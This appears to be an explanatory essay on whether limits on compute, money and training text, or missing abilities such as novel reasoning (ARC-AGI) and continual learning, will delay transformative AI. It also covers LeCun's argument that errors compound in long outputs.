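**Growth in computation.** The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether limits on electricity, chips, data or signal delays in ever larger neural networks would stop this growth before 2030. It concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by then, and that electricity was the tightest of the four limits. It expected that by 2030 a single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one) and that several linked sites could draw considerably more.

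Under the scaling law above, 10,000 times the computation cuts the prediction error by only 37%, but a reduction of that size can make a model much more useful. GPT-4 was trained with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story consistent for a page. Anyone who judged usefulness by prediction error alone would have underestimated the improvement.

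Investors were still funding AI scaling in 2026. Epoch AI's tracking, as reproduced by Backlist, shows companies building data centres to open in late 2027 and early 2028 that will be larger than any now running. But investors could change their minds quickly. A fall in AI share prices would reduce training budgets long before any physical limit did, and this may be the most likely way for scaling to stop early. Even so, a crash would have to keep investors away for a very long time to delay transformative AI by decades. The dotcom crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies without delaying the internet by anywhere near that long.

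### Ord on the price of thinking longer

Toby Ord, whose median for AGI is 2038, accepts that reinforcement learning opened a second route. But he argues that this route takes a lot of compute, and that developers have already made the gains that needed little. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds $9 million, which raises the total by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, ten times as much of it raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. By xAI's account, Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. After that point, further tenfold increases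 depend on growth in the total budget.

Ord also thinks that scaling up reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve models. From the charts OpenAI published for o1, he estimated that a given improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute as in inference compute. If so, most of the gain has to come from letting models think for longer. A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. If an answer costs one cent and a model has to think a hundred times as long to get it right, each answer costs a dollar, however many the company sells.

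Epoch AI replied that the framing is useful but the burden is probably temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. It added that there is very little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and a few published charts are indeed weak evidence for a forecast about 2027.

Costs moved in both directions in 2026. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it cost about twice as much to run and performed only a few per cent better. Ord would expect that result. By September, however, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of the updated Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, using a third as many output tokens. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a further five-point gain on a test of professional work, at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The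 price per token fell by only 20%, so most of that saving must have come from using fewer tokens and from cheaper reuse of text the model had already processed. These last figures are OpenAI's own, and companies choose which tests to advertise.

Both sides can be right, because Ord describes the price of the first system to reach a new level, and Epoch AI describes the price some time later. A slow forecast depends on how long the price takes to fall. If AI first does a job at ten times the cost of a human worker, and that cost then falls by two-thirds a year, it will match the human's cost in about two years. Ord's argument implies a delay of decades only if costs stop falling or the first version is thousands of times too expensive.

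Construction schedules give some support to his date of 2027. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, when it expects a return to trend. If the largest sites stop growing for a time, the largest training runs could well do the same, although companies can also train across several sites. However, according to Globaia's summary, the testing organisation METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the following twelve months. METR's judgement covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

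Money seems to be the hardest limit to avoid. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and over $6 trillion in 2037, which is about a fifth of current annual US GDP. Nobody will spend that much on a training run unless AI has already transformed the economy, so growth in spending has to slow within the next ten years or so. Progress will then depend more on better chips and algorithms.

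Whether such a slowdown would make slow forecasts right depends on how far AI still has to go when it happens. If the pace of progress halves in 2027, transformative AI that was five years away would become ten years away, and twenty years would become forty. Forecasters can't use the ECI to estimate the remaining distance, because nobody knows what score would correspond to transformative AI.

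## The forecast that training text will run out

Pretraining takes text as well as money and chips, and people write text much more slowly than companies build data centres. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. The text has to run out at some point, but that would not necessarily end rapid progress. Researchers at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of the date in 2022. In 2024 they pushed the date back by about four years, and they think AI will probably keep improving after it.

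### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of high-quality text with the size of training sets, the largest of which held about 2 trillion words and had been doubling every 16 months. The paper counted three kinds of text that developers preferred: scientific papers (up to 170 million, at about 6,000 words each, or a trillion words), digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). It assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, with filtered web text as most of the rest, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion). It projected that developers would use up this high-quality text by about the middle of 2024, and almost surely before 2027. The much larger stock of low-quality text would last until about 2032 or 2040, depending on how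 demand was projected.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revises the estimated stock of text to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Two findings led to the revision. Carefully filtered web pages train better models than books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. Together these raise the old figure of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The 2022 version had listed better filtering of poor text among the developments that might prove its forecast wrong.

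To turn a stock into a date, they needed to know how much text a training run uses. A rule of thumb says that a given amount of computation goes furthest with about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the network). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens,

C = 6 × N × D, and N = D/20, so C = 0.3 × D².

On this simple version, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 5 × 10²⁸ and expected the largest run to reach that size in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

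The computation a training run needs grows with the square of the amount of text, so a fourfold increase in computation only doubles the text required. If demand for text doubles every year, the date it runs out depends little on the size of the stock. The top of the range, 1,000 trillion tokens, is ten times the bottom but would last only 3.3 years longer.

The date also depends on what developers want from a model. A smaller network trained on more text than the rule recommends is cheaper to run, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely follow the rule for models they intend to sell. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text would run out by 2027 if developers exceeded the rule by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of 100. Meta had exceeded it by a factor of ten for its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

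### From a shortage to a halt

News coverage in June 2024 made the estimate sound more final than it was. A report carried by PBS (2024) said AI systems could soon run out of "what keeps making them smarter". A photo caption in Fortune (2024) said the study had found that a bottleneck could hurt OpenAI in the near future. One of the researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, did tell reporters that the field might struggle to keep up its pace. But the paper concludes that developers will probably overcome the shortage by turning to other kinds of data and to methods that need less data.

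Even without any new method, progress would continue after the text ran out, because developers could make the network bigger while keeping the training set fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains would level off once they matched those from a hundredfold increase in computation with plenty of text. At the recent pace, computation grows that much in a little over three years.

Anyone who expects a halt lasting decades must therefore also assume that models' abilities depend on fresh human text, that repeated passes over old text add little, and that text written by models is useless. They must also assume that private text and other media will stay out of reach and that developers will fail to get more out of each example. The first assumption is already partly false, as the gains from reinforcement learning show.

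### Training on the same text again

The main evidence on repetition comes from more than 400 training runs by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In one comparison, they trained a network of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of fresh text, and the same network four times over on 44 billion tokens. The second network's prediction error was only 0.5% higher. They fitted a formula to the runs in which each further pass is worth less than the last:

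D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

The bottom rows overstate the value of repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that runs with too many passes got worse, which their formula cannot represent. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the decline directly on networks of up to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. So the small, heavily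 trained models that companies like to sell can tolerate more repetition, but they also need more text.

The 300 trillion tokens already include the benefit of repetition, so using these results to argue that the text will last beyond 2028 would count that benefit twice.

Chai and Xiong also found that, with a fixed pool of text, more computation eventually makes the model worse. However, they kept the same training method throughout, and Kim and colleagues had already shown how much the method matters. Kim's group used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With standard settings, larger networks soon began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. Raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength prevented this, and performance kept improving as the networks grew. Training several networks separately and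 averaging their predictions helped further. The best group of five did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited computation gave a factor of 5.17.

They also tried this on a model that was already trained. A group of eight networks given 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single network given 73 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the single network used older settings. Changing only the batch size (how much text the network processes between adjustments) had raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% on the 4 billion tokens.

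Nobody has published such a test anywhere near the scale of the largest models. The stock of text is more than a million times larger than 200 million tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested their main results only up to 1.6 billion tokens. The gain showed no sign of shrinking over that range.

If demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency postpones the shortage by only 2.4 years, so efficiency has to keep improving. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Nobody knows how much of this comes from using text better, but most of it would have to in order to keep up with demand that doubles yearly. Demand cannot double forever, though, because growth in spending has to slow. If budgets stopped growing and the same money bought 27% more computation each year, the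 need for text would rise by only 13% a year. A fivefold gain would then last more than 13 years, and money would be a tighter limit than text.

Models could probably learn far more efficiently from text. People speak about 16,000 words a day on average, and someone who heard that many every day would hear fewer than 120 million by age 20. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. People also learn by seeing and doing, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that fluent language doesn't require trillions of words.

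### Training on text that models write

If models could write their own training text, the supply would be practically unlimited. The usual objection is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), using a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained the model further on a set of real articles and had it write an artificial set of the same size. They then trained the next model on that set and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

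When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the next model has no data about the disease, and neither does any model after it.

In a second experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every generation. The models got only slightly worse.

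In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old training data with model-generated text and adding that text to the old data. They trained a series of small networks on short children's stories. When each network's output replaced the previous training set, the prediction error rose from 1.82 for the first network to 2.39 for the fourth and 2.91 for the tenth. When they kept all the earlier data and added the new stories, the fourth network's error was 1.74. The larger amount of data alone doesn't explain this, because the error was 2.18 with an equally large set made up entirely of the latest network's stories.

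They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² as much as the first, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The error can therefore never exceed 1.64 times that of the first model.

Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the damage generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, cites a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further improvement. But the main comparison in *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, whereas a developer who has already used all the real text can only add synthetic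 text to it.

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions count any increase in error as collapse, and others count only error that grows without limit. In one image experiment the error doubled and then levelled off, which one team called collapse and another called avoiding collapse. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two papers are not independent. His group accepts that the loss of rare cases is a real danger.

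Evidence that developers can avoid collapse is also not enough to refute the forecast. Gerstgrasser's fourth network had four times as much data as the first, yet its error was only about 4% lower. Stories that a model makes up with no outside check contain little new information.

Rewriting real documents works better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a method of generating new text from a limited set of real text. In an experiment that also used small models, the method was worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the originals. Rewriting can help a model learn what a document contains, but it can't supply facts that nobody has written down.

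### Where data is still short

The predicted range of dates for running out of training text began in 2026, and the best models were still improving at least as fast as the earlier trend. That is some evidence against an imminent halt, but it doesn't show whether developers have found ways around the shortage or have not yet reached it, because the companies with the strongest models do not publish what they train on. Outside evidence suggests that the limit is at least affecting them. *Generating Pretraining Tokens* describes leading developers as moving from a shortage of computation to a shortage of data, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that many published models and datasets already include synthetic text, mostly rewritten documents.

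Private text would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both might triple the largest estimate of web text, which would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Rival companies hold these messages, and using them would violate people's privacy. Video is plentiful. A few years ago, people were uploading 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, which comes to 28 trillion tokens a year at the 30 tokens per second that Villalobos and colleagues assume. It is unclear how much of that would improve a model's reasoning or writing.

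Some fields are already short of data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that one large web collection has around 100 million tokens of usable text for Basque or Slovenian.

Mathematics and code are the easiest of these shortages to fix, because a program can discard a model's wrong answers. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought they were the main areas where synthetic data reliably helped. Medicine, law and management are harder because the result of a treatment or a negotiation may take years to appear, experts disagree about what a good answer is, and organisations never write down much of their know-how. A model trained on examples it wrote itself in these fields may repeat its mistakes.

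Companies can pay people to fill some of the gaps. If a thousand specialists each wrote at the pace of a professional author who finishes a 100,000-word book in six months, they would produce about 250 million tokens a year, slightly more than Kim's group used for their main experiments. Replacing a trillion tokens of general text would take four million authors working for a year. Hiring experts is a realistic way to improve AI in a particular profession, but not to replace the text that the web supplies. Progress in fields where work can't be checked automatically may depend on how quickly companies can collect examples from experts.

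## Missing ingredients: reasoning about new problems and learning on the job

Developers can buy more computation and, up to a point, more text. Some sceptics think the obstacle is an ability that present systems lack and that more computation and text will not give them. This missing-ingredient argument needs the same four premises as any argument about an obstacle, plus one about scale (the third below).

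1. The deficit is real, and not just an artefact of one test.
2. Transformative AI requires the ability.
3. Bigger versions of the same systems will not acquire it.
4. Researchers will not find another way to supply it before the forecast's date.
5. Nothing else can stand in for it.

As with other obstacles, people mostly offer evidence for the first premise. They rarely offer much for the last two, which are about methods that nobody has invented yet.

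The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early argument of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time hoped to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that much of what people know is skill and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. That has held up well, since the systems that eventually learned to handle everyday language did so from examples. He also doubted that a program could play chess at master level by searching through possible moves, because strong players see at once which few moves deserve attention. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but fast search worked well enough to win without playing that way.

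### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In an easy one, the first grid in each pair might contain green outlines, and the second the same outlines filled in with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second without being told the rule. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

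Language models did terribly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. Chollet explains why in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing, where a prompt fetches and runs the program that fits it best. This can produce any amount of skill at familiar tasks, but a new task needs a new program, which plain language models could not build by combining old ones. Simple brute-force searches had scored up to 50% years earlier, so a lack of computation was not the whole problem.

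A breakthrough by an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, prompted the article. The model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one. OpenAI had also trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested one without that training.

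ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that take people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, sets the score for each level at

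(moves a person needs ÷ moves the AI uses)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, so a finished level earns at least about 4%, and the best launch score of 0.5% meant that models were finishing very little.

The table adds later scores from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and from ARC Prize's *Results*, its running list.

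| Test | Early score | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% | 100% |

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

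### How much depends on the harness

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), co-written by Ted Sanders of the ten-step estimate, attributes the low score to the official harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes back its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, a step called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

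The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the Provider Adapter, where it keeps its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

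Many news reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a huge gain for two months. ARC Prize's November scores are listed without a harness, so GPT-6.2's 100% shouldn't be read as a 37-point gain over Astra's 62.7%.

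Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That suggests it needed a record of the game more than long deliberation before each move.

### Which premise failed

Chollet seems to have been right that plain language models lacked something that making them bigger would not supply. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models without reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles. The weak premise was that research would take a long time to fill the gap. In December 2024, five years after he published the puzzles and less than two years after GPT-4 came out, Chollet himself wrote that OpenAI's o series "fixes that".

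Anyone who had used the deficit to predict that progress would take decades would also have had to assume that a missing ability requires a new kind of AI. That assumption was wrong in this case, since developers built reasoning models on top of the pretrained networks they already had.

A sceptic can reply that the models still have the deficit and have merely practised. The foundation believes that developers trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether they meant to or not. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbers for the colours, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Some smaller models' scores also fit this suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that could handle novelty in general should have done better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although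 the harness may account for part of the gap.

Practice is a weaker explanation for the best models' results. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and designed them to differ from the published ones. A developer could still have trained on thousands of home-made games, and outsiders can't check whether one did. OpenAI offers some further evidence, a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, however, so it wasn't entirely new.

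Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would need far more moves than people even when it solved a game. This forecast of a missing ingredient failed quickly. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with $13 to $18 for the human testers.

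Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize thinks Astra is meaningful progress, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. Chollet had already said in 2024 that passing his tests would not amount to AGI. He will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

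That is a reasonable definition of AGI but a poor guide to transformative AI. A system could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did while still failing at some task a child finds easy. So for each new gap, forecasters need to argue separately that AI can't be transformative without closing it.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after training. Employees need to remember what they learned the week before, which a player doesn't need to do after mastering an ARC game. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, and whatever it works out during a session is lost unless something saves it.

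The best-known argument that language models can't learn on the job is Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed their mistakes and learned what his audience liked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they can learn this way, and less because of raw intelligence.

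Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

He estimated that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In a later essay, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025, he expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but he expected reaching the human level to take another five to ten years.

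Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was a little more cautious. In October 2025, Patel published an interview with him titled "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy summarized his view as "the problems are tractable, but they're still difficult".

Neither man predicts that progress will take decades. Patel argues that models can't yet learn on the job and that AI must be able to do so to be transformative, but he doesn't think the research will take very long. He writes that seven years is plenty of time, since OpenAI had only just released its first GPT model seven years earlier. He thinks solving the problem could have explosive effects, because copies of one model could work in every job at once and pool what they learn.

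Patel's essay does allow for a much later date. He thinks training compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year beyond 2030. If continual learning has not arrived by then, he expects the chance of AGI in any given year to drop sharply, and life might look fairly normal into the 2040s. This later forecast depends as much on limits to spending growth as on the lack of continual learning.

Some critics dispute that the deficit exists. Miessler's *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* calls it a "Skill Issue" and says the limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. That may be true of transcripts, but it doesn't explain why businesses with full-time AI teams report the same problem. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes models that companies still have to guide repeatedly in December 2026, as though they were new employees.

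The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a better objection in a comment on Patel's essay. He agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks most tasks have a different bottleneck. He thinks that when AI falls behind a programmer over three hours, it is usually because the AI gets confused, not because it lacks an employee's six months of experience. If he is right, a lot of work could be automated before AI is capable of continual learning. One of the people behind AI 2027 commented that automated research would probably deliver continual learning sooner, with even odds of it arriving by the end of 2028.

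### Substitutes for learning

The argument also needs the premise that nothing can do the work of continual learning. There are at least three candidates.

**Long context.** A model can improve within a session without any change to its parameters, because its input includes everything that has happened so far. Patel found that after he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, it made good suggestions for the next one. Astra's games are stronger evidence, since it worked out unfamiliar rules and then played more efficiently than most people. But the median human attempt at one of those games lasted 7.4 minutes, while Patel is asking about an editor who has worked for a client for six months.

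**Written memory.** A model can also save notes, as people do. Astra invented its own shorthand for the games, recording where objects were and the order of moves to make. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, such as one to find a path through a maze and another to predict where the guards would walk.

Patel doubts that summaries can hold everything that matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard for, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him, since Astra did much worse when it kept only the notes it chose than when its reasoning was preserved. But the better setup also used compaction, so summaries can work well, at least for games whose rules fit into a few lines.

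Devotion AI Labs, the start-up in Tech.eu's article, is building a separate model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites requests before they reach the main model. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks AI fails to learn from an organisation's experience mainly because of how companies design and deploy it, and not necessarily because of its architecture. He has a commercial interest in this view, and the article gives no results for the company's model.

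Developers can also update a model's parameters every week or every night. Inc. Russia describes a start-up called Trajectory, which connects an open model to a customer's software, collects feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey uses Trajectory to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts.

The difficulty is that each lesson takes a lot of data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer corrects an AI assistant 20 times a day, and the assistant needs 1,000 corrections to change a habit that a junior colleague would change after one. Learning from that lawyer alone would take 50 working days. Pooling the corrections of 50 lawyers would take one day, so the assistant could learn rules that all 50 share faster than any junior. It would still be slow to learn what a particular client dislikes.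 Law firms may also refuse to pool their corrections because contracts are confidential.

Retraining has a technical problem too, called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says it is "totally curable" with an algorithm that he and his former student Khurram Javed have worked on (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sutton thinks present systems amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, but as a founder he may be too optimistic about the problem his company is trying to solve.

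AI companies instead mostly teach skills before release. They pay for practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel regards this as a sign of weakness. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. This leaves out a possibility in between. A company has to teach Excel only once, and every copy of the model then knows it. Teaching in advance could therefore automate a great deal of standard work without anything like human learning, though it is a poor way to teach the habits of a single office.

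### Why one fixed deficit is limited evidence

People who expect fast progress like to point out that sceptics keep naming missing abilities and that AI keeps acquiring them. Past success is some evidence about the next case, but less than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much a short record is worth. After n successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another at

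(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Three successes give 80%, and one gives 67%. The three ARC tests measure closely related abilities, so they should count as closer to one success than to three.

The rule also depends on the next case resembling the earlier ones, and continual learning is harder to test. A computer can mark an ARC puzzle instantly, so developers can generate and check millions of them. Only people can judge how well a video editor understands a client's taste, so feedback comes at the speed people work. Developers also tend to fix the easily tested weaknesses first, so the record of past fixes looks better than the prospects for those that remain.

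Greenblatt replies that the remaining differences are of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is close to how reinforcement learning works. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but he sees it improving on both counts. If he is right, continual learning will probably arrive through a series of partial improvements rather than on a single date.

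Patel's forecast can be tested in 2032. By then, an AI editor that has worked with him for six months should understand his preferences as well as a person would. Anyone who expects the lack of on-the-job learning to delay transformative AI until 2045 needs to explain why solving it will take more than twice as long as Patel expects, and why retraining and written memory will not be adequate substitutes in the meantime.

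## Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound in long outputs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that small mistakes pile up as a model writes an answer, so a long answer is almost certain to go wrong.

Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, which is why researchers call them autoregressive. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

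P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

LeCun argues that the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) is right 0.004% of the time. He concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was making this argument by March 2023, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that he was still making it in September 2025.

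### What the formula takes for granted

The algebra is correct, but it supports a forecast of slow progress only if errors are independent, e stays the same throughout an answer, nothing can repair an error, and developers can't lower e fast enough to matter. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). He also accepted in tweets that training can make e smaller, though he said it can never eliminate the problem. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the tweets.

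If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps but fixes most of these errors without adding new ones, its long outputs are far more likely to be correct than if it left the errors in place.

| Errors repaired | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun is right that the chance of a correct output still falls exponentially with length when a model can fix its mistakes. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps and fixes 99% of them has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps with no error left unfixed. But a forecast of slow progress also requires the valuable tasks to stay out of reach for decades while e, the error rate per step, keeps falling.

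Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, take the same formula and draw an optimistic lesson from it. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e), or about −ln(s) / e when e is small.

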